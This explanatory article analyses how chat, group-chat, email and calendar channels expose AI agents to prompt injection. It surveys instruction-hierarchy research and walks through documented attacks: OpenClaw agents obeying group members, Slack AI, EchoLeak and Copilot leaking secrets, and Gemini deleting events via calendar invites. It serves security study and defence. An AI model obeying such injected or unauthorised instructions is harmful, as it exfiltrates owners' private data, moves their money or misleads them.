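# How the deployment channel shapes an AI system's exposure to injected instructions

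## What injected instructions are and what a channel changes

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. The operator is the company or developer that runs the system, and the user is the person it serves. The term dates from 2022 and applies to software that runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve the application. If the model complies, it follows an instruction the recruiter did not authorise.

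An injected instruction does more damage when the system can act on it. A language model that can call tools (functions that do things like send an email or run a command) is an agent, and agents take in text from many places while they work. The deployment channel is the route by which content reaches the model and its actions go out, such as a group chat, an inbox, a browser, or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). The same model can be fairly safe on one channel and easy to redirect on another, because the channel determines who can write to the model, how the software labels what they write, and what the model can do afterwards.

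### One sequence of text

A language model receives its whole input as a single sequence of tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one. That sequence can include the operator's rules, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and a web page it has just received. The model computes the next token from the entire sequence, and nothing in this process separates instructions from information.

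Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models, which take commands and content in the same input, to early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices. A caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch, until a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel.

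### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Developers rely on labels instead. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. It divides the sequence into messages and gives each one a message role, a label indicating to the model where the text came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for the application's builder, user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for whatever a program returns. The application, not the model, sets the role. A label therefore records where the harness's programmers decided to put a piece of text, which may not match who wrote it. For example, OpenAI says the user role also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

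Labels have little effect until a model is trained to act on them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that the models of the time often gave an operator's rules the same priority as text from strangers, and they trained a model to prioritize system messages, then user messages, then tool results. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. They counted every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on all their main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data. The model also refused some harmless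 requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

OpenAI's later work puts the rule in terms of sets. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start from B₀, all possible responses, and go down the ranks from system to developer to user to tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

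A lower-ranked instruction narrows the set of acceptable responses if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and is ignored if it is not. Taken literally, this rule permits many instructions that an owner would object to. For example, an email that asks the agent to forward the inbox does not contradict a request to summarise the inbox, because one response could do both. The hierarchy therefore needs a further rule for outside content. The *Model Spec* gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some. Wallace and colleagues similarly told the model to ignore instructions that were merely unrelated to the task.

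Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that kept revising its attempts. When people then attacked the trained model, changing approach as they went, it kept to the higher-ranked instruction in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before the training. It still failed in about one case in eight, and its score for ordinary chat fell slightly. Other papers refine the training method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates training pairs from two competing text-processing instructions and computes both answers by running code.

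In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give some evidence about why a gap remains. They built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages under different labels, so that only the label could make a difference, then tested them on text that was written like a user's message but carried the tool label. In one model, the style outweighed the label, and the probe put the probability of "user" at 87.6% and of "tool" at 9.3%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data (send private data to someone who should not have it), the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

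The probes need access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems, so it is uncertain how far the figures apply to those systems. But the finding matters for interpreting any good test score, because a model can resist an injection either because it has identified the text as outside content or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance should extend to attacks nobody has tried before.

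### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection the attacker is the person at the keyboard. Someone uses a company's translation service, for instance, and tries to make it do another job or reveal its operator's rules. The usual victim is the operator. (A jailbreak is a related thing with a different aim: it tries to get round the safety behaviour that a model learned in training, and may not contradict any instruction from the operator.)

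In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in content the system reads while working for its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They noted that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker never uses the system directly, and the person at risk is usually the user.

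Greshake and colleagues sorted the attacks by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can put the text on a web page or in a code repository, where a search later retrieves it, or send it, most simply by email. They also described a user who copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chat. Any labeling scheme has trouble with this case, because the attacker's words are now part of the user's own message. It is best to define untrusted content by authorship, as anything in the model's input that someone other than the operator or the owner could have written, whatever its label. The owner is the person on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow.

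### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner opens a chat app and asks an agent to summarise the unread mail. The harness puts the operator's rules and a list of tools into the model's first input, then adds the owner's sentence under the user label. No stranger has written any of this input. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to the mail tool for the unread messages. The harness checks that its permissions allow the call, runs it and receives the mail.

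Outside text enters when the harness appends the emails to the conversation as a tool result and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Anybody who knows the owner's address may have written part of that sequence. The model produces either the summary or another tool call, and the loop repeats until the model ends its turn. If an email contained an instruction and the model followed it, the next output would be a tool call that the owner never requested, and it would reach the harness in the same form as the legitimate call before it.

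*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark that attacks a working agent through live test accounts, describes the harness's check as a gate that can allow a call, hold it for a person to review, or block it. Where the gate is permissive, protecting the owner's mailbox from instructions in a stranger's email depends mainly on the model's own judgement.

An injected instruction can harm a user without stealing any data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The reply looks complete, and the user misses the deadline.

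Computer security has an older name for this situation, the "confused deputy", which is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone else. The sender of the marketing message could not log in to the mailbox, but the agent could, and it used the owner's access on the sender's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it cannot make that check reliably, and that designers should plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. This seems the right way to decide which tools an agent should have, though it would be too pessimistic as a forecast, since models ignore most injections in published tests.

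### Four properties of a channel

The mail example contains the four things that vary from channel to channel. One is who can write to it. An inbox accepts messages from nearly anyone, whereas a private chat normally carries only the owner's words. Settings matter here as much as the type of channel: the agent in *LivePI*, an open agent program called OpenClaw, by default accepted messages from any member of a group chat, including people who had no right to contact it privately. (Whether a message really comes from the person it names is a further problem, forged identity.)

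The channel can also affect which role the content receives. Zhao and colleagues found in OpenClaw's code that emails reached the model as tool results, but a group member's message arrived under the same user label as the owner's. They consider this a main reason their group-chat attacks succeeded far more often. Developers can make the same mistake by pasting a third party's document into the message that holds their own instructions, which removes the role distinction that hierarchy training relies on.

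The third property is what the agent can read and do. Leaks are mainly a risk when an agent can both read private information, such as mail, and send messages. The *LivePI* agent had a mailbox, a command line and a cryptocurrency wallet, so a successful injection could make it send a payment.

Finally, the channel can affect whether a person sees the content before the agent does or the action before it runs. An owner may read an email first or approve a tool call, and these are separate safeguards. Seeing only the final reply provides neither. Most agents keep a record of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider those logs too long and complex for people to check in practice.

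### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers compare systems by attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal under a study's own rules. Zhao and colleagues count a success only if the injected text influenced the agent and the agent carried out the malicious goal. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which, for most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide the attack, so an attack that worked but showed in the reply would count in the first study but not in most scenarios of the second.

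The choice of denominator can change the success rate just as much. The competition's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. But participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate per submission was 12.8%.

Dziemian and colleagues call these percentages an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, advantages real attackers would seldom have. They also say that the results do not represent how often attacks occur in the world, so neither percentage is the chance that a given owner will suffer an attack. The bound does not cover an attacker who can write to the same agent repeatedly.

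Exposure depends on how many hostile messages arrive as well as on the share that succeed. Suppose a private inbox receives one injection a month and 2% succeed. An attack would then succeed about once every four years. If a public support address received ten a day, an attack would succeed about every 20 days, even with a model four times as robust (a 0.5% success rate). Persistence also increases exposure. At a success rate of 0.5%, the lowest for any model in the competition, 200 independent attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

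## One-to-one chat and group chat

The least exposed deployment is one person typing to a chatbot that has no tools. The operator wrote the rules and the person wrote everything else, so the input contains no third-party text and indirect prompt injection cannot happen. The person may still try to override the operator's rules, which is direct injection, but the model can only reply on that person's own screen.

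### How other authors enter a private chat

*Prompt injection*, a page in the security guide for the agent program OpenClaw, warns that pasted logs and code, attachments and search results can carry hostile instructions even if the owner is the only person who can message the agent. Pasted text becomes part of the owner's message, but an uploaded file has a clear beginning and end. OpenClaw places the text of an attached document between markers that identify it as external and untrusted. The markers are only text, so they help only if the model treats what is between them as untrusted.

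When a chatbot can search the web, the user no longer chooses all the text it reads. People usually know where a document they upload came from, and they may have read it, but a search brings in whatever pages match the query, and anyone can publish a page. If the chatbot can only search and reply, the likely harm is a wrong or slanted answer, such as a recommendation for the attacker's product.

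Memory prolongs exposure to injected instructions. Suppose a chatbot reads a web page on Monday and saves a note about it, and the harness adds saved notes to every later conversation. An instruction that got into the note would still be in the input on Friday, even if the owner hadn't pasted or searched for anything that day. The note may also look more trustworthy than the page did because the chatbot wrote it.

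Private messages from several people can end up in the same conversation. When a stranger messages an OpenClaw agent privately, the program by default replies with a pairing code and ignores the stranger until the owner approves them. But according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, all private messages go by default into one session, a continuing conversation with a single history. If the owner approves a second person, the model reads both people's messages in the same history. A setting gives each sender a separate session, and OpenClaw's audit command recommends this setting when it detects more than one person.

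### What a group adds

The owner of an agent in a Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp or Discord group does not fully control who else is in the group. Another administrator can add a member, someone can share an invitation link, and a company's Slack workspace may include contractors as well as colleagues. OpenClaw uses its owner's WhatsApp account rather than one of its own, so it can see any group the owner belongs to.

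According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner delegated to it. For example, a colleague who cannot open the owner's mailbox can ask an agent with access to read it. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) can read the transcripts of every other session on the same installation, so a request from a group could draw on the owner's private conversations. It can also run commands on the host computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw's developers chose these defaults for one owner or a team whose members trust each other, which the members of a group chat may not.

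In group chats where OpenClaw answers only messages that mention it, it also keeps the messages between mentions, up to 50 by default, and gives them to the model as context with the next request. When the owner asks the agent what the group decided about Friday, most of the text in the model's input comes from other people.

### Fifteen commands from a group member

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent would obey a group member who told it to do something harmful. They put an OpenClaw agent and an attacker's account in the same groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. On each platform, the attacker addressed the agent by name and made five separate requests: find wallet files and email the findings to an outsider, turn off the machine's firewall and security updates, download and run a script, send out a summary of the private inbox, and transfer a small amount of cryptocurrency. All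 15 requests succeeded on each of five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The attacks also worked when the attacker's account had never paired with the agent and so could not have messaged it privately.

With only 15 cases, a model with a true success rate of 82% would still succeed in all of them about one time in 20. But the models came from five companies, and a failure common to all the models suggests a cause in the software they shared.

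Zhao and colleagues attributed the failure partly to how OpenClaw labels text. It labels group messages "user", the same as the owner's messages, but labels email and web text "toolResult". The attacker's request therefore ranked as high in the instruction hierarchy as a request from the owner. OpenClaw separately restricted some tools to the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Hardened baseline in 60 seconds*, the built-in restrictions stop other senders from using the tools that schedule jobs and control OpenClaw itself. They do not cover the general command-line tool through which the agent in the test could reach its mail and wallet functions.

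The label probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The group messages were plain requests to the agent, whereas the test emails disguised the same five goals in various ways, and the agent saw them only after the owner had asked it to check the mail. Zhao and colleagues did not test the same message under both labels, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the difference the label explains.

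A message's label can also depend on how it reaches the agent within a single product. In *BrokenClaw Part 1*, the security researcher veganmosfet (2026) asked OpenClaw to put untrusted email under the tool role instead of the user role when a feature automatically passes new Gmail messages to the agent. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the agent fetched the mail with a tool, and it arrived as a tool result. An owner therefore cannot assume that "email" or "chat" always carries the same label.

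### Is an unauthorised command an injection?

One objection to the group-chat result is that it does not involve indirect prompt injection, because the attacker asked the agent for something and the agent did it. OpenClaw's developers describe most of the program's failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the reports also show a way past an access policy, an authentication check or a sandbox.

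The objection is mostly right about classification. The group message itself started the agent's work; the agent did not come across it while doing a task for its owner. The attack is closer to direct injection by someone who should not have had the owner's authority, or to an ordinary failure of access control. The owner loses the same money either way, but the distinction affects how to interpret the 100% and how to fix the problem.

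The requests were not disguised, so the result is weak evidence of how well the five models recognise disguised instructions. The models may have had some evidence of who was speaking, since documentation in the code change *fix: default groupPolicy to allowlist* describes OpenClaw appending the sender's name and number to WhatsApp group messages. But a name inside the text has no rank in the hierarchy, and it helps only if the model has information about whose orders to refuse. Training models to detect injections would probably do little to stop them from following a polite, clearly worded request from an unauthorised person. The harness can handle such requests more reliably by checking the sender before the model runs and limiting the tools available for that sender's requests.

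Relabelling every group message as a tool result would be too restrictive. OpenAI's rules give tool results no authority of their own, so an agent that followed the rules strictly would ignore a colleague's question about a meeting as well as a demand for the wallet. Most people in a group should be able to ask for some things and not others. None of the standard message roles grants this partial authority, which is another reason to put the permissions in the harness.

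Checking the sender does not help, however, when a trusted person starts the agent's work and somebody else's text redirects it. The security company PromptArmor described a case of this kind in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, published in August 2024. Slack AI was an assistant that answered questions by searching a workspace's public channels and the private ones that the questioner could read. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user had stored a secret key in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the workspace, but no access to that channel, posted instructions in a public one. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both posts, and the answer included a link whose address contained the key. A click would have sent the key to the attacker's server. (Some chat apps load links automatically to build previews, which can remove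 the need for a click.)

Slack at first told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient and that it intended members to be able to search all public channels. After PromptArmor published, Slack said that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It described the risk as limited to an attacker who already had an account in the workspace. The search did work as intended. The leak arose afterwards, when the assistant put the attacker's post and the user's secret into one input. Restricting who could query the assistant would not have prevented this, because the user was allowed to ask.

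A similar problem arises when developers treat a trusted person's request as approval of everything the agent then reads. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, tested a coding assistant that began work when a project's owner tagged a bug report. The assistant then received the report and all its comments, which strangers could write. The assistant's developers argued that anyone who applied the tag was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues disagreed, because people cannot consent to instructions they have not noticed, and the text the assistant read could differ from what the owner saw. Mentioning an agent in a group chat is similar, since it sends the agent other people's recent messages along with the owner's question.

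### What OpenClaw has changed

Zhao and colleagues ran their tests with OpenClaw's group policy set to "open", which lets any member of a group address the agent. They describe this as the default, but OpenClaw's own records conflict with that. A code change replaced "open" with "allowlist" as the default for WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack, Signal and iMessage. OpenClaw's *Groups* (2026) already describes groups as restricted in a copy dated 12 January, about ten weeks before the version that was tested. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their result applies to agents with an open policy, whether or not their owners chose it. With the "allowlist" policy and an empty list, OpenClaw would have blocked the attacker's messages before they reached a model.

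The restricted default was still in place in late November 2026. OpenClaw's *Security* describes group access as limited to a list, usually with a requirement to mention the agent, except on a few workplace channels that trust everyone in the workspace. The program's audit command can also switch common open group policies to lists. OpenClaw still supports the open setting, which its access guide calls a normal choice for a private room of trusted people. That seems reasonable for a family or a small team, as long as the owner remembers that the open setting also gives access to anyone who joins later.

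OpenClaw appears to have changed less in how it treats the messages it accepts. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, as shipped with version 2026.6.9, a message that mentions the agent is a "user request", whoever sent it. In rooms where the agent listens to everything, messages that don't mention it are also treated as user requests by default. Owners can choose to treat these as "room events" instead, which the model receives as quiet context. The categories do not separate the owner from other permitted senders, though they are OpenClaw's own and do not prove which role the model receives. Quiet context can also have lasting effects, since an agent that processes a room event can still update its memory, according to OpenClaw's *Ambient room events*.

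The developers have added information about origin elsewhere. GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026), a security advisory from February, describes how OpenClaw stored messages from one agent session to another under the user role, without recording where they came from. The fix added a marker that identifies them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22455* covers the same flaw and advises developers not to rely on the role alone to determine a message's authority. By May, OpenClaw's *Groups* described group names and participants' labels as fenced, untrusted information. Labelling errors continued, however. OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns output from scheduled tasks that an outside service could trigger. OpenClaw recorded this output as trusted system events until version 2026.4.20.

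Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, marks incoming messages more explicitly. The *Channels reference* describes a message from an outside service as a "channel event" inside a tag, whose attributes give details about the message. The model can therefore see that the text came through a channel, but the harness still has to control what the sender may do.

### What allow-lists and mention rules leave open

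OpenClaw has several settings for groups, and each checks a different thing.

| Setting | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Group policy | Whether the agent accepts messages from all groups, listed ones or none | With "open", any member can give orders |
| Allow-list | Which groups or people can start the agent's work | Quotes and history from people who are not on the list |
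| Mention rule | Whether a message must address the agent to start its work | Anyone the policy admits can mention the agent |
| Context visibility | Whose quotes and earlier messages reach the model | Everyone's, unless the owner changes the default |
| Tool limits by sender | Which tools the agent can use for a given person's request | Other people's text inside that request |

The scope of an allow-list depends on the platform. An owner can list individual senders for WhatsApp and Telegram, but OpenClaw's group list for Slack contains channels, so approving a channel does not by itself distinguish between the people in it. A list of people also depends on a reliable identifier, because anyone can copy a display name.

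The mention rule keeps an agent from answering every message, which gives attackers fewer opportunities, but it does not verify the sender's identity. On platforms that report replies, a reply to one of the agent's messages also counts as a mention, although it does not bypass a sender list.

These settings can all work as designed and still let an injection through. Suppose a contractor posts instructions in an approved Slack channel without mentioning the agent. The mention rule keeps the post from triggering the agent, but OpenClaw saves it as context. An hour later, the owner mentions the agent and asks for a summary of the day. Because the owner passes the sender check, the agent handles the request with its full set of tools, and the contractor's text is part of the input. OpenClaw warns that sender limits apply to the person making the request and don't authenticate quoted text, room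 history or attachments. Showing the agent only context from listed senders would help in groups that have such a list, but the June documentation still described this protection as planned and uneven across platforms.

The checks can also fail because of errors in the code, as several flaws disclosed in 2026 show. On Slack, OpenClaw passed thread messages from unlisted people to the agent when a listed person replied in the thread, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026). Version 2026.4.2 fixed this. The database rates the flaw as low in severity, at 2.3, and OpenClaw's policy is to treat the mere visibility of such text as something to harden, not as a breach. That is fair if the model ignores the text, but if the model follows it, the sender list has failed in its main purpose of keeping unlisted people from instructing the agent.

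Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24764* describes an earlier Slack flaw that could put a channel's topic and description into the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model. Someone who could edit the topic might therefore have written text that the model ranked above the owner's requests. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

Other errors let the wrong events past the checks. On iMessage, until version 2026.2.14, approval to message the agent privately could also count as permission to give it orders in a group (Sonatype, *CVE-2026-26328*). On the workplace app Feishu, OpenClaw could mistake an emoji reaction in a group for an event in a private chat and apply the private chat's rules (GitLab, *GHSA-m69h-jm2f-2pv8*, 2026). On BlueBubbles, a bridge to iMessage, group reactions got past the mention rule (GitLab, *GHSA-mw7w-g3mg-xqm7*, 2026). A better model would not have prevented these errors,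 because they arose in the code that determines who is speaking and where. The disclosures are not evidence that anyone used the flaws against a real owner.

An owner can also limit what the agent can do in a group. OpenClaw keeps group conversations in separate sessions from the owner's private chat, and OpenClaw's *Groups* describes a configuration in which the private chat keeps its full tools, while group sessions run in a sandbox with messaging tools and no access to the command line or the owner's files. An instruction in the group's history could still make the agent post something false or embarrassing, but this configuration would have blocked the command-line route to the mailbox and the wallet. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default.

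## Email and calendars

Anyone who knows an inbox's address can send mail to it, whereas the owner of a group chat can restrict its membership. Owners usually want their inboxes open because customers, recruiters and new suppliers all begin as strangers. An allow-list of senders would block most strangers' injections, but it would also block much of the mail that makes the inbox useful.

The assistant also reads messages that nobody asked it about. When the owner asks about a project, the harness searches the mailbox and adds any matching messages to the model's input. Heinzelmann and Port (2025) examined an email client that adds a ChatGPT-like assistant to a Google mail account, and found that the model could act on instructions in an email the user had not interacted with. Leaving suspicious mail unopened, the standard advice for people, therefore does little to protect someone who uses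 an assistant.

An email account holds contracts, medical letters and password-reset links, and it can send messages to anyone. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. An inbox assistant with permission to send has all three as soon as the owner connects it.

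### Summarising, drafting and acting

An assistant that only summarises emails can still mislead its owner. The security company Forcepoint ran ordinary emails and emails containing injected instructions through an unprotected summariser. The summary of the injected email gave different dates and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, and it left out much of the other information. Nothing in it indicated tampering. The test shows that this harm is possible, but it didn't measure how often it would happen in a commercial product, which would normally have some defences.

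When an assistant only drafts messages, the owner sees the text before it is sent. This helps if the owner reads the whole draft and checks the recipient, which people do less carefully the more drafts they approve. An assistant that acts without approval can send, forward, delete or file messages before the owner knows. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, advises people not to let the assistant send mail without their approval.

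Developers can also restrict sending in code. Nylas, which sells an email API, recommends checking every recipient against a short approved list before a message goes out. The code blocks any address not on the list, even if the model chose it. Nylas's reason is that sending, unlike reading, can't be reversed.

Controlling what an assistant can send is worthwhile, but an assistant can also leak data when it is asked only to read. In a demonstration by PromptArmor, a user asked Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to summarise recent mail. One untrusted email contained an injection, and the assistant submitted the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a Google Form that the attacker controlled. Superhuman fixed the problem promptly. A list of approved recipients would not have stopped the attack, because the assistant sent no email. An owner judging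 the risk should therefore consider everything the software lets the assistant do during a request, even when the user asks only for a summary.

### EchoLeak

The best-known email attack, EchoLeak, could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email, and Copilot did not need to send any email itself. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, disclosed the flaw in June 2025, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail, files and chats. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means the software searches for material relevant to a question, adds it to the model's input and has the model write an answer from it.

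The EchoLeak attack began with an email from an outsider. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the email together with internal material. The model then followed the email's instructions and put private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, which delivered the information to the attacker. EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

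Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that several protections failed in sequence. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for cross-prompt injection, the company's name for indirect prompt injection. The model's answer then got past a filter that was supposed to remove outside links. The software loaded images automatically, and its content security policy, a list of the addresses a page may contact, included a Microsoft Teams service that could pass on the image request. Only the classifier had to interpret the meaning of text. The other protections were conventional software controls, and blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the leak even after the model had obeyed the email.

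Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, which is the material in the model's input, including whatever the search has retrieved. One attack would therefore not have exposed all of a company's files, but the material could come from any of the user's connected Microsoft 365 services, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

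Copilot's permission system did not prevent the leak, because the employee was allowed to see all the information. The same was true in the Slack AI case. The researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, argued that an "underprivileged" email should not be able to interact with privileged data at all. This rule is stricter than checking the user's access and would be hard to apply fully, since people often want an assistant to answer a stranger's email using internal files.

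Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft finished patching it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. Willison considered EchoLeak an extended version of a leak already found in a dozen products, which suggests that the patch fixed one instance of a common type of flaw.

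A year later, Varonis Threat Labs found another way to reach the same data. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how clicking a malicious link could expose a user's emails, meeting details and login codes through Copilot's search. The instructions arrived in the link, so even perfect screening of incoming mail would not have detected them.

### False alerts in Copilot summaries

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes a flaw that could let attackers exploit people's trust in Microsoft's Copilot. Permiso added instructions to the end of otherwise ordinary emails and asked Copilot to summarise the emails. In some cases the summary ended with a false security alert and a link. Readers who would distrust such an alert in a stranger's email might believe it in a panel with Microsoft's name on it.

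The result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Permiso tested three places:

| Where the user asked | What Permiso observed |
|---|---|
| The "Summarize" button in Outlook | Refused when the injection was obvious; less consistent with longer, more natural emails |
| The Copilot chat pane in Outlook | Usually ignored the instructions or refused, but complied in some email clients |
| Copilot in Teams | Most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's addition |

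All three have Copilot in their names, and most users would have no reason to expect their protection to differ. Permiso does not report how many times it ran each test, so its results support a ranking of the three but not a success rate for any of them.

More seriously, in one test the injected text led Copilot to look up the user's recent Teams messages and include information from them in the attacker's link. Clicking the link would have sent that information to the attacker. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack needed a click, and Permiso says theft was not guaranteed, because it also depended on the user's permissions, how the program displayed links and the organisation's other security controls.

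Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft finished patching all affected products on 11 March and published the flaw the next day as CVE-2026-26133. The GCVE (2026) entry includes a US government assessment from 16 March that lists no known exploitation. Permiso also notes that the security group 0DIN had earlier produced a similar false warning in Google's Gemini for Workspace, so the weakness was not limited to Microsoft.

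### When an email starts the agent

In the cases so far, the assistant came across the hostile email while doing something the user had asked for. Some agents instead start work whenever mail arrives, so the attacker chooses when they run, and the owner may not be at the computer.

A GitLab advisory describes a severe example in AgenticMail, software that connects agents to email. An incoming message could wake an agent that ran with its permission checks turned off, and the software copied the message's sender, subject and preview directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands, edit files and use the operator's own login. The software's reply-handling feature checked that replies came from the operator, but the more powerful wake-up feature had no such check.

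Manus, a general-purpose agent that runs in the cloud, also accepts tasks by email. Fadilpašić (2026), in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, reported in October that researchers at Salt Labs had found a way around its guardrails. According to *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI, Manus can connect to Gmail, Google Drive, the payment service Stripe and the code host GitHub. It runs each task in a separate virtual machine, where the agent has full control and unrestricted internet access. A successful attacker could have exploited this access. The separate machine helps protect other tasks and the owner's computer, but it protects the mailbox much less, because the Gmail connector works on the real account wherever the agent is running.

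### Calendar invitations

Outsiders can add text to a calendar much as they can to an inbox. The sender of an invitation writes its title, description and location, and many calendar programs add the event before the owner accepts it. When the owner asks an assistant what is on today, the harness retrieves that event along with the owner's own entries.

The main demonstration of instruction injection through this channel is *Invitation Is All You Need*, a paper published in August 2025 by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair. They sent users of Google's Gemini assistant calendar invitations that contained instructions. When a user later asked Gemini about their schedule, the assistant could follow those instructions and delete events or operate smart-home devices such as lights and a boiler. The researchers told Google in February, and Google added protections before the paper was published.

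As the smart-home result shows, a calendar entry can cause harm outside the calendar, depending on which other tools the assistant can use in the same conversation. An email usually sinks down the inbox as newer mail arrives, but a calendar event comes up again on its date, and a recurring event can come up every week. Calendar owners can reduce the risk by setting the calendar to add invitations automatically only from people they know.

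### Attacks in real mail

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. Criminals have also started putting injections in email, though for a time few of them were aimed at assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen in real mail tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious message as harmless. (Confusingly, Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls these attacks "indirect" and attacks on assistants "direct".)

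Microsoft (2026) had a similar experience when it searched email for hidden instructions to AI systems. From 9 February the search returned many more matches, but these were finance-themed phishing emails whose senders had used invisible characters to get past filters. Counting emails with hidden text would therefore overstate the number of prompt injections.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* on 7 October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. On 22 October, Sublime Security observed an invoice-fraud campaign designed to do the same.

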